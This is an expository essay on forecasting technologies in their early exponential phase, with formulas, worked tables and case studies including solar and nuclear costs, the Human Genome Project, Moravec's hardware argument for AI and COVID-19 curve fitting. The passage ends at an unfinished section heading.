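# Forecasting exponential technologies while their growth still looks slow, and what this means for AI

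## Exponential growth, S-curves and deep uncertainty

Technology forecasters estimate what a technology will be able to do, or what it will cost, in the future. Governments and companies depend on these estimates when they decide which power stations to build or which research to fund. Much forecasting relies on the observation that many technologies improve by roughly the same percentage every year, sometimes for decades. This exponential growth is hard to judge early because a technology that starts from very little can double its performance many times and still be useless, then overtake its competitors within a few years. Other technologies looked just as promising at the same age but ran into obstacles that nobody had foreseen. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, since several measures of what AI systems can do have grown exponentially and forecasters disagree about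 how long that will continue.

### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal period. It then also doubles at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is its doubling time. A quantity that starts at x0 and has a doubling time of T reaches, after a time t,

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T)

In everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean "fast", but the definition requires only regularity. Savings that earn 1% a year grow exponentially, with a doubling time of about 70 years. (For small percentages, dividing 70 by the yearly growth gives the doubling time in years.)

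A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. On a chart one metre high with its top edge at 1,024, it reaches the top after twenty years.

| Year | Value | Height on an ordinary scale | Height on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 cm | 0 cm |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 cm | 20 cm |
| 8 | 16 | 1.6 cm | 40 cm |
| 12 | 64 | 6.3 cm | 60 cm |
| 16 | 256 | 25 cm | 80 cm |
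| 18 | 512 | 50 cm | 90 cm |
| 20 | 1,024 | 100 cm | 100 cm |

On an ordinary scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the curve stays within two centimetres of the bottom for eight years and climbs half the height of the chart in the last two. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples. Every doubling takes up ten centimetres, so the curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The percentage growth in year 18 was the same as in year 3.

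If the quantity only becomes useful at around 500, it spends most of those eighteen years in a slow early phase, already growing exponentially but still far below the level at which anyone needs or notices it. The logarithmic chart makes this early growth visible, but it also gives the step from 1 to 2 the same height as the step from 512 to 1,024, which can mislead a reader who cares about amounts.

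### The S-curve

Exponential growth in the physical world ends sooner or later. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of a nutrient. A curve that starts out exponential, bends and levels off is an S-curve, and the standard formula for it is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population:

f(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

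Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. r is the growth rate at the start, before the ceiling has any effect. t0 is the turning point, the time when the curve reaches half of K and adds the most per year.

Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to K · exp(r(t - t0)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.693/r. Long after t0, that term is close to zero and f(t) is just under K. The proportional growth rate is r(1 - f/K), so it falls linearly as f rises and is half its initial value at the turning point.

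Suppose a logistic curve has the same start and early doubling time as the series above, but a ceiling of 1,024 and a turning point in year 20. In year 8 it is at 15.8, against 16 for the pure exponential, and in year 12 it is at 60, against 64. A modest measurement error would hide either gap, so nobody can estimate the ceiling from early data. By year 20 the logistic curve is at 512 and the exponential at 1,024. By year 28 they are at 964 and 16,384.

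The logistic curve is a convenient model, but real technologies need not follow it. The curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, and its formula includes a ceiling, K, without explaining what causes it.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two other formulas, both about cost, do much of the work in technology forecasting. Moore's law began with computer chips. As *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) recounts, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. Researchers later found steady exponential improvement in many products that have nothing to do with computing, usually at slower rates, and stretched the name to cover them. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wrote the generalised law as

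p_t = p_0 · e^(μt)

where p_0 is the cost at the start, p_t the cost after t years, and μ the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. Solar modules have fallen in cost by about 10% a year since 1980, which makes μ roughly -0.105. At that rate something that costs 100 today costs 90 next year, 35 in ten years and 12 in twenty.

Wright's law replaces the calendar with experience. It goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, and under it the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, stated it in logarithms:

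log(cost) = log(cost of the first unit) + ω · log(cumulative production)

The exponent ω is negative. If it is -0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by 20%. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth costs 64, and after ten doublings a unit costs about 11.

The two laws often predict the same fall in cost. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years. Under Wright's law with a 20% reduction per doubling, the cost then falls 20% every two years, or a little over 10% a year, which is Moore's law with a particular μ. In general μ = ωg, where g is the growth rate of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues found that production tends to follow a fairly smooth exponential, so it is seldom clear from past data which law fits better.

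Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when somebody intervenes. If a government doubles its orders for a product, only the Wright's law forecast changes. But using Wright's law this way assumes that production causes the fall in cost, and the causation may partly run the other way, because cheaper goods sell better. Some technologies' costs also fell while production hardly grew.

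Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law includes an upper limit like the K in the formula for an S-curve. Moore's law is a straight line when cost is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and Wright's law is a straight line when both cost and production are. Both lines continue indefinitely, so anyone who forecasts with either law assumes that the trend won't level off before the forecast date.

### Risk, uncertainty and unknown obstacles

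Most later discussion of uncertainty starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). For Knight, a situation involves risk when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn but knows roughly how many. A situation involves uncertainty when it is too unusual to belong to any such group. Whether a new kind of reactor will ever be cheap looks like an uncertainty in this sense.

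Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than people often make it. He allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common feature. Farmer and Lafond did similar grouping when they pooled the cost histories of 53 technologies to estimate how far costs typically stray from their trend. Pooling turns part of the uncertainty into risk, provided that the next technology resembles the ones in the pool.

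*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation study, applies the stronger term "deep uncertainty" where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes the forces at work, what probabilities to put on its variables, and how to value the outcomes. The study adds that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may come to dominate the long-term future. For forecasters, unlike policymakers, disagreement about values matters less than the possibility that the list of outcomes is incomplete. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) separates situations in which analysts can bound the range of plausible futures from those in which they know only that they do not know.

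The same division applies to obstacles. Chip engineers have long known that they cannot make a transistor smaller than an atom. That is a known obstacle, even if nobody could be sure when it would begin to slow progress. An unknown obstacle is one that forecasters did not list. The rail tunnel under the English Channel, which opened in 1994, is an example from outside technology forecasting. Marchau and colleagues note that most of the passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators made in response, and that twenty years after opening the tunnel still did not carry the predicted traffic. Forecasters knew that ferries existed, so an obstacle can be "unknown" in this sense merely because nobody wrote it down. The forecast then fails in the same way as it would if nobody could have seen the obstacle coming.

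Climate researchers disagree about whether to assign probabilities to deeply uncertain outcomes. Some argue that the science does not support reliable probabilities for future emissions and climates. Others reply that if experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. Knight's view of individual conduct gives this reply some support, since he held that a person facing a single decision ends up treating an opinion as odds, whether or not it is based on statistics.

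### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A point forecast gives a single value, such as the price of solar modules in 2030, while a probability forecast gives the chances of different outcomes. Using data on 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This lets planners weigh the bad case, which a point forecast leaves out. A point forecast can be dangerous if the uncertainty is large and people take the single number seriously.

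A single outcome seldom shows whether a probability was right. If modules had become more expensive by 2030, a forecast that gave this a 5% chance could still have been right, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Forecasters are therefore judged over many forecasts. One test is calibration, which means that observed frequencies match the predicted probabilities (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021, *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*). When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

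A good forecaster needs more than calibration. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also has to tell the wet days from the dry ones, which *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls sharpness.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. For yes-or-no questions the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it as

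Brier score = average of (f - o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance. Each event that happens scores (0.9 - 1)² = 0.01, and each one that doesn't scores 0.9² = 0.81, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. If nine of the ten events happen, the forecaster does better than that, with an average of (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09. If only five happen, the average is 0.41, which is much worse.

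Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their opinions. Squared error meets this requirement because if a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, the expected score is (f - p)² + p(1 - p), which is smallest when f equals p. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten real forecasts for a period with three rainy occasions. On a scale from 0 to 2, double the modern one, they scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

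It is much harder to build a record of good calibration in forecasting when technologies will mature than in forecasting the weather, because weather forecasters get a result every day, while a technology forecaster may wait twenty years for one.

### The forecaster's two errors

A forecaster who looks at a technology in its slow early phase can mistake a small quantity for a stagnant one and dismiss the technology just before it takes off. The forecaster can also make the opposite error, assuming that growth will continue at the same rate when it is about to stall.

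Solar and nuclear power show how little a technology's starting position helps in predicting its later cost. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. According to Farmer and Lafond, the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear electricity in the United States had become two or three times more expensive, and for several decades expert forecasts of its cost had been too low by a factor of about three.

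Forecasters who try harder to avoid false alarms are more likely to miss a technology that takes off, and vice versa. A good average score can hide such a miss. If one young technology in twenty takes off, a forecaster who gives every one a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 0.05, while a forecaster who correctly gives each a 5% chance gets 0.0475. The scores are almost equal, even though the first forecaster ruled out the one that took off.

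## Why a fast-growing technology can look unpromising for years

A forecaster who rules out every young technology can seem right for a long time, even about one that will take off, partly because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. But even a forecaster who understood exponential growth perfectly would have trouble, because sales, successful trials and other usual signs that a technology works can stay close to zero while it improves at a steady rate.

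### The usefulness threshold

Most uses have a usefulness threshold, a level of performance or price that a technology must reach before anyone has a reason to adopt it. A battery that can drive a car for three kilometres is useless to someone with a thirty-kilometre commute, and doubling its range to six kilometres doesn't help.

A technology at 1% of the threshold has to improve a hundredfold, which takes log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings. If it doubles every two years, that takes about thirteen years, and halfway through it has reached only 10% of the threshold. A forecaster who watches it climb from 1% to 4% in the first four years and extends that growth in a straight line would predict another 128 years to reach the threshold, when it will take a little over nine.

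The economist Robin Hanson made roughly this kind of forecast in 2012. He asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*).

Some users will adopt a technology at a higher price or lower performance than others. Solar cells were worth buying for satellites decades before they were cheap enough for rooftops, and sales to a small market like this can fund improvements while everyone else still has good reason to ignore the product.

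### Pass/fail tests and noisy measurements

A pass/fail test gives the same result for a technology at 1% of the threshold as for one at 50%. It hides progress most when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. For example, a machine that must get twenty steps right in a row may fail most attempts for years, even if engineers halve its error rate every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Chance of completing all twenty steps |
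|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

Someone who ran fifty trials a year would almost certainly see no successes in year 0 and probably one or none in year 1. The machine would then seem to suddenly start working in year 2, although its error rate had fallen by the same proportion each year.

Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argued that this makes present scores a poor guide to tasks AI systems cannot yet do. In March 2025 AI systems performed very badly at robotics and at whole remote jobs, and extending such scores in a straight line might have put success decades or even centuries away. Erdil also looked back at a 2016 article in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The list does not include programming, mathematics or image generation, which were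 all prominent AI abilities by 2025.

Measurement error can hide growth even when the scale is continuous. Suppose a technology starts at 1% of the threshold and doubles every year, and each measurement is typically off by five percentage points. In three years the technology gains seven points, but chance alone will often make two measurements differ by that much. The growth begins to stand out only in the fourth year, when the total gain reaches fifteen points.

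Whether measurement error hides early growth depends on the kind of error. If each measurement is off by 20% of the quantity being measured, a single doubling is usually visible. An error of fixed size can hide early doublings, and rounding is a common source of such errors. If energy statistics are rounded to the nearest percent, a power source whose share grows from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.4% is listed at 0% each time.

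### The formative phase

Thresholds and measurement problems can hide growth that is already under way. Many technologies also spend years in a formative phase, when engineers and firms try out designs, find the first customers and build up suppliers. Use of the technology may not grow steadily during this phase. In *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, Wilson (2012) found that the units of an energy technology, such as turbines, get larger only after an often prolonged period of experiments with many small ones. The industry's fastest growth can come up to twenty years after this increase in size.

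Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured the formative phase of sixteen technologies. They counted from when a firm first sold the product as a continuing series, rather than as a one-off, to when 2.5% of potential users had adopted it. The average was 22 years and the median 20. Because other start and end points are defensible, they also calculated the longest duration that any combination of their indicators would give for each technology, which averaged 75 years.

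| Technology | Main estimate (years) | Longest estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 85 | 168 |
| Electric bicycles | 35 | 114 |
| Cars | 23 | 82 |
| Wind power | 15 | 115 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 55 |
| Nuclear power | 13 | 22 |
| Jet aircraft | 7 | 40 |
| Catalytic cracking (oil refining) | 4 | 5 |

The gap for wind power is large because the first applications date from the 1890s and serial production in Denmark began almost a century later. The years between were not the flat early part of a single smooth exponential.

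Technologies that fit into existing systems got through the phase faster. A jet could use existing airports, whereas the steam engine brought mines and factories a new kind of power. But Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies into these groups by judgement, and they had only sixteen cases. Unit size and initial cost did not seem to explain how long the phase lasted, and newer technologies did not clearly get through it faster than older ones.

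These durations are a reason for patience, but a forecaster can't conclude from them that a technology in its twentieth year is about to take off. All sixteen technologies had already reached a mass market when Bento and Wilson chose them. A technology that is still unused after twenty years may be in its formative phase, or it may have failed.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. It began in October 1990 and was scheduled to take fifteen years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made it a standard illustration of exponential growth. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) records a version in which only 1% of the work was complete after seven years and critics called the goal impossible. Kurzweil considered the project exactly on schedule,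 because 1% doubled every year for seven years is more than 100%.

The 1% figure is about right. In 1993 the project's managers already expected to miss their 1995 goal of ten million human bases, a third of one percent of the genome. By October 1998, eight years in, the laboratories had finished about 180 million, or 6%. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres, later put progress at that stage at a "disappointing" 10%, which may include unfinished sequence. The project therefore probably passed 1% between 1995 and 1998, which is consistent with Kurzweil's account.

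In *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, a history by former staff of the US genome institute, Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson recall scientists who did not believe the project could be finished on time or within budget. By the project's midpoint in 1998, researchers working on it expected to do both, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint (1998)*.

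Kurzweil's explanation for the late surge is weaker than his figures, because the organisers never planned to sequence at a steady pace. Guyer and colleagues describe two phases of data production, mapping and then sequencing. Laboratories could read DNA only in short pieces, and the maps provided landmarks for putting the pieces in order. The energy department's *Human Genome Research* explains that existing methods could in principle have done the whole job in 1990, but at an unacceptable cost, so the project spent much of its early effort on making mapping and sequencing ten to twenty times more efficient. Human Genome News' *NCHGR Sequencing Workshop Studies Goals, Technology, Training* (1993) reports that participants at a planning workshop in April 1993 proposed a target for 1998 of 100 million bases of human and mouse DNA combined. Even if all those bases had been human, meeting the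 target would have left the project only about 3% complete at its midpoint.

The build-up then came in steps. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, records that the US genome institute announced grants for pilot sequencing projects in January 1996. The institute, by then called NHGRI, later chose the first recipients of full-scale funding from pilots that had finished at least 15 million bases by December 1998. Waterston credited new sequencing machines with part of the acceleration. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* gives more weight to the private company Celera, whose rival effort spurred the public project to add resources.

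World sequencing capacity was about 200 million bases a year in 1998, and Human Genome News reported that laboratories expected to produce at least 600 million in 1999. By November 2002 the Human Genome Project's capacity was above 1,400 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. The three figures may not measure quite the same thing, but capacity seems to have tripled in one year and then little more than doubled in the next three. At 1,400 million bases a year, laboratories could read a human genome in just over two years.

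Exponential improvement did contribute. The cost of a finished base fell from about 50 cents in October 1998 to under 9 cents four years later, halving roughly every twenty months. The 1993 workshop's proposals also depended on further improvement, since at its proposed 1998 capacity of 100 million bases a year, the rest of the genome would have taken nearly thirty years. The finished share grew from 6% in October 1998 to completion in April 2003, doubling about every thirteen months on average, close to Kurzweil's figure. But that average reflects a planned change of task, a large purchase of machines and a race with a competitor as well as falling costs. A forecaster in 1997 would have learned more from the cost per base and the funding plan than from the percentage complete.

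### Moravec's computing-power argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that critics of AI were making a similar mistake. By the late 1990s, researchers had promised intelligent machines for decades and had little to show for it. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves as fast as its researchers' computers do, and that the computing power available to them had stayed nearly constant for most of the field's history. Computing had become much cheaper, but funding for AI had fallen, and researchers' computing power began to grow only shortly before he wrote. If he was right, the decades of disappointment showed only what AI could do with very little computing power.

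Moravec estimated how underpowered computers were by comparing them with the retina, which detects edges and motion much as computer vision programs do. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an excerpt from his 1998 book, estimates that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS. Scaling up from the retina is the doubtful step, because it assumes that programmers could imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate the retina. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach the required speed in the 2020s.

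Moravec had held this view since the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe computer was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His view went against the prevailing one in the field. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec called this belief a giant mistake in a commentary on the 1998 paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

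Hans Moravec's earliest forecast was badly wrong. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, estimated that brains were a million times more powerful than computers and that the gap could be closed in ten years. That would have taken about twenty doublings of computer power, one every six months. In 1988, no machine was close to human level.

The 1998 hardware forecast has held up much better. Erdil estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure in roughly comparable units, and judged in March 2025 that AI developers could already match that. About two years earlier, they had also begun training models with more computation than a human brain performs in its first thirty years. Moravec's remark about terabytes of knowledge looks prescient too, now that developers train models on very large collections of text.

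McCarthy was partly right, however. Erdil noted that the systems of early 2025 still fell short of people in many areas despite having enough hardware, and concluded that their learning algorithms were worse than the brain's. AI has advanced a long way since then, but brain-scale hardware evidently did not produce human-level ability immediately. Nor has anyone ruled out that a 1970s computer could have run an intelligent program, had someone thought of one. The safer reading of Moravec's argument is that AI needed powerful enough hardware, among other things, and that its failures before that hardware existed were weak evidence about its prospects.

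Hanson also argued in the 1998 commentary that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. The relevant trend is different if progress depends on the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher. A forecaster who uses Moravec's argument therefore has to decide whose computing power to plot. In the decades Moravec described, the price of computing and the power available to AI researchers followed very different trends.

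### Most unpromising technologies are unpromising

People tell stories about the projects that succeeded, such as the Human Genome Project, which looked hopeless when it was 1% complete. Anyone promoting a useless technology can cite the same story. Bento and Wilson describe how firms typically crowd into a young industry with competing designs before one design comes to dominate and many of the firms leave. Guyer and colleagues recall that genome staff had to expect many of the risky projects they funded to fail. Neither source gives a failure rate for technologies in general, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

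Suppose 100 candidate technologies all start at 0.1% of the level at which they would be useful. Ten improve by 60% a year and the other ninety do not improve at all. After five years the ten growers have improved about tenfold (1.6^5 = 10.5), to 1% of the useful level, and they will reach that level in about the fifteenth year. Until then none of the 100 is useful, so a forecaster who checks only for usefulness still has a 10% chance of picking a grower. That forecaster could dismiss all 100 and miss the ten growers, or back all 100 and be wrong about ninety.

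Over time, a forecaster can separate growing technologies from those that aren't growing by measuring the underlying quantity on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each measurement is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The forecaster measures every candidate at the start and again later, then selects those whose measured growth on the logarithmic scale is more than about half of what a growing technology should show.

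| Test | Growers that pass (of 10) | Flat candidates that pass (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful after five years | 0 | 0 |
| Measured value up more than 1.26-fold after one year | about 7 | about 31 |
| Measured value up more than 3.2-fold after five years | about 10 | about 2 |

After one year, fewer than one in five of the candidates that pass are growing, because there are so many flat candidates that the ones passing through measurement error outnumber the growing ones. After five years, about five in six of those that pass are growing.

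The test works only if the forecaster has something to measure and knows that more of it leads to usefulness. The genome project was unusually favourable because its managers could count finished bases, and nobody doubted that about three billion of them would complete the genome. Moravec could measure computing power just as easily, but he and McCarthy disagreed about whether enough of it would lead to intelligence. For other technologies, the most convenient measure may have no connection with usefulness. For example, the number of scientific papers about a technology can double every three years while the technology gets no closer to working.

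A forecaster who chooses the measure after seeing the data can nearly always find one that is growing. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would show human-level consciousness by 2029, complained to O'Keefe that Kurzweil was good at having "a lot of curves that point up to the right".

The forecaster also needs a rough idea of where the threshold lies, though a mistake about it matters less when growth is fast. If the true threshold is ten times what the forecaster believed, a technology that improves by 60% a year reaches it about five years later than forecast, and one that improves by 10% a year reaches it 24 years later.

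## Why early data cannot reveal when growth will slow

After finding a technology that really is growing, a forecaster needs to estimate how long the growth will last. Before the turning point, fitting an S-curve to the data seldom shows when that point will come or where growth will level off, because whatever will eventually slow the growth has almost no effect on the early figures.

### The gap between a logistic curve and an exponential

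Far below its ceiling K, a logistic curve f(t) with early growth rate r and turning point t0 closely follows the exponential

E(t) = K · exp(r(t - t0))

Dividing the logistic formula by this exponential gives

f(t)/E(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(t - t0)))

The right-hand side is the same as 1 - f(t)/K, so

(E - f)/E = f/K

The percentage gap between the logistic curve and the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is 1% below the exponential, and at the turning point, which is half the ceiling, it is 50% below.

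The table shows two technologies that both start at 1 and double every two years. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other has a ceiling of 100,000.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 1.6% |
| 12 | 60 | 64 | 6% |
| 16 | 204 | 255 | 20% |
| 20 | 506 | 1,014 | 50% |
| 28 | 942 | 14,100 | 93% |
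| 40 | 999 | 91,300 | 99% |

By year 8, both technologies have grown sixteenfold, and a forecaster would need measurements accurate to about 1% to tell them apart. One ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other, but reaching it takes only 6.6 more doublings, so the turning points fall in years 20 and 33.

### How noise hides the bend

Suppose each reading is typically off by 20%. The shortfall exceeds that only after the technology passes 20% of its ceiling. The exponential is then at 25% of the ceiling, since 0.2/(1 - 0.2) = 0.25. It doubles twice more to reach 100% at the turning point, so the bend becomes visible about two doubling times before then. In the table, this happens in year 16 for the lower ceiling, which gives four years' warning.

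Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster already knows the growth rate. A forecaster who has to estimate the rate from the same readings will mistake part of the bend for slightly slower growth. Suppose the forecaster has perfect readings of the lower curve every two years up to year 16 and fits a straight line to them on a logarithmic scale. The line has a doubling time of 2.07 years instead of 2, and the last reading is only 8% below it. If the forecaster refits the line at year 20, when the technology has reached its turning point, the last reading is 25% below it.

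Averaging more readings helps if their errors are independent. About 400 readings would cut a typical error of 20% to 1%. But a technology may produce only one useful reading a year, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that affects every reading.

With no errors at all, three readings are enough to determine a logistic curve. For equally spaced readings y1, y2 and y3, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, give a formula for the ceiling that amounts to

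K = y1 + (y2 - y1)² / (y2 · G), where G = y2/y3 - y1/y2

G measures how far growth has slowed, and is zero if the quantity grew by the same factor in both intervals. Because the formula divides by G, a small error in G greatly changes the estimated ceiling when G is close to zero. For the lower curve in the table, exact readings from years 0, 4 and 8 give the correct ceiling of 1,000. If the last reading is 1% too low, the formula gives about 470. If it is 1% too high, G is negative and no logistic curve passes through the three points.

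Prasse and colleagues also tried the method on the first COVID-19 waves in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa. Logistic curves fit the first third of each wave well, but they gave useful forecasts for only about four days ahead and underestimated the final number of infections. Their rule of thumb is that nobody can forecast an outbreak accurately while its case numbers still form a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

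Estimates of the ceiling improve once the data extend past the turning point. John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* simulates a curve with a true ceiling of 1 and readings with a typical error of 0.05, which is larger than the curve's starting value. With sixteen readings that stopped at the turning point, the fitting software found no answer. When the readings extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

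Theodore Modis, who had fitted S-curves for 22 years, gave a more encouraging estimate in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He reported that data covering half the curve, with errors of 10% per reading, give the ceiling to within 20% at 95% confidence. His errors were smaller than Cook's in the early part of the curve. But his estimate applies to data that reach the turning point, and it assumes that growth is logistic.

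### Growth that does not follow a logistic curve

Real technologies need not follow the logistic formula, in which growth slows from the start, at first imperceptibly. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Two such curves that differ only in their ceilings are identical until the lower one starts to slow, so nobody could tell them apart before that point, even with infinitely many perfect readings.

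*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares five curves with the same starting level and initial growth, but different assumptions about how growth slows. Four level off, at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2, and the fifth never does. A forecaster with early data would have to guess which assumption is right as well as estimate the numbers in the formula. If a product's first buyers are enthusiasts who behave quite differently from everyone else, for example, early sales contain no information about where sales will level off.

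Curve-fitting programs still produce an answer, but they tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits made before the turning point typically place it close to the present and put the ceiling at about twice the current level. Modis noticed the same bias and tried to correct for it by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

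The bias matters because it makes the slowdown look imminent no matter when the forecaster fits the curve. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters, not all of whom fitted curves, have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, while production went on rising. Oil was a favourable case for forecasting a peak, because there was plenty of data and the amount in the ground was finite.

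### The Spanish COVID-19 forecast

Forecasters of epidemics understand the cause of growth better than most technology forecasters do. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether this lets them predict the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading. Their model divides the population into people who can catch the disease, people in confinement, infected people, and people who have recovered or died. Four daily rates determine how people move between these groups:

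- β, the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start;
- d, the share of infected people who recover or die each day;
- q, the share of unconfined people who enter confinement each day;
- p, the share of confined people who leave it each day.

While only a small part of the population has caught the disease, infections grow at first at a rate of β - d per day. After a lockdown begins, the rate gradually changes to

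β · p/(p + q) - d

Here p/(p + q) is the long-run share of uninfected people who are out of confinement. The epidemic peaks and shrinks if the new rate is negative, but returns to exponential growth with a longer doubling time if it is positive. Case numbers bend downwards on a logarithmic chart either way, so the bend doesn't show that the lockdown is working well enough to shrink the epidemic.

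Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's daily figures from 1 to 29 March 2020. Spain had closed its schools on 11 March and begun a strict lockdown on 14 March. Their Bayesian method kept the whole range of parameter values compatible with the data, weighted by plausibility, instead of choosing the single best set. The middle values were roughly β = 0.425, d = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007. At these values, infections double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and every 31 days in the long run under it. If 0.3% of confined people left confinement each day (p = 0.003) instead of 0.7%, the epidemic would shrink.

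The Spanish data were compatible with both outcomes, with the epidemic peaking in 26% of the plausible cases and the lockdown only slowing it in the other 74%. Spain tightened its restrictions on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast had assumed that the restrictions would stay as they were, so the peak does not show that the 26% was too low. Three weeks after the peak, the end of the epidemic was still hard to predict, and the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

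To test whether poor data were to blame, Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from the model's own equations, using the middle values above. The lockdown fails with those values, but a fit to the growing phase gave it a 3% chance of success and allowed a wide range of future case numbers. A fitting method designed for real data has to allow for some scatter, so it leaves small uncertainties in the parameters even when the data are perfect and could in principle determine them exactly. Exponential growth magnifies these uncertainties. Growth rates of 20% and 22% a day, compounded continuously, produce case numbers that differ by a factor of 1.8 after thirty days and 3.3 after sixty.

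More data did not always help either. The range of forecasts sometimes widened as the researchers added more days of data, and near the boundary between success and failure, a few new figures could change the forecast considerably.

### Where the comparison with technology holds

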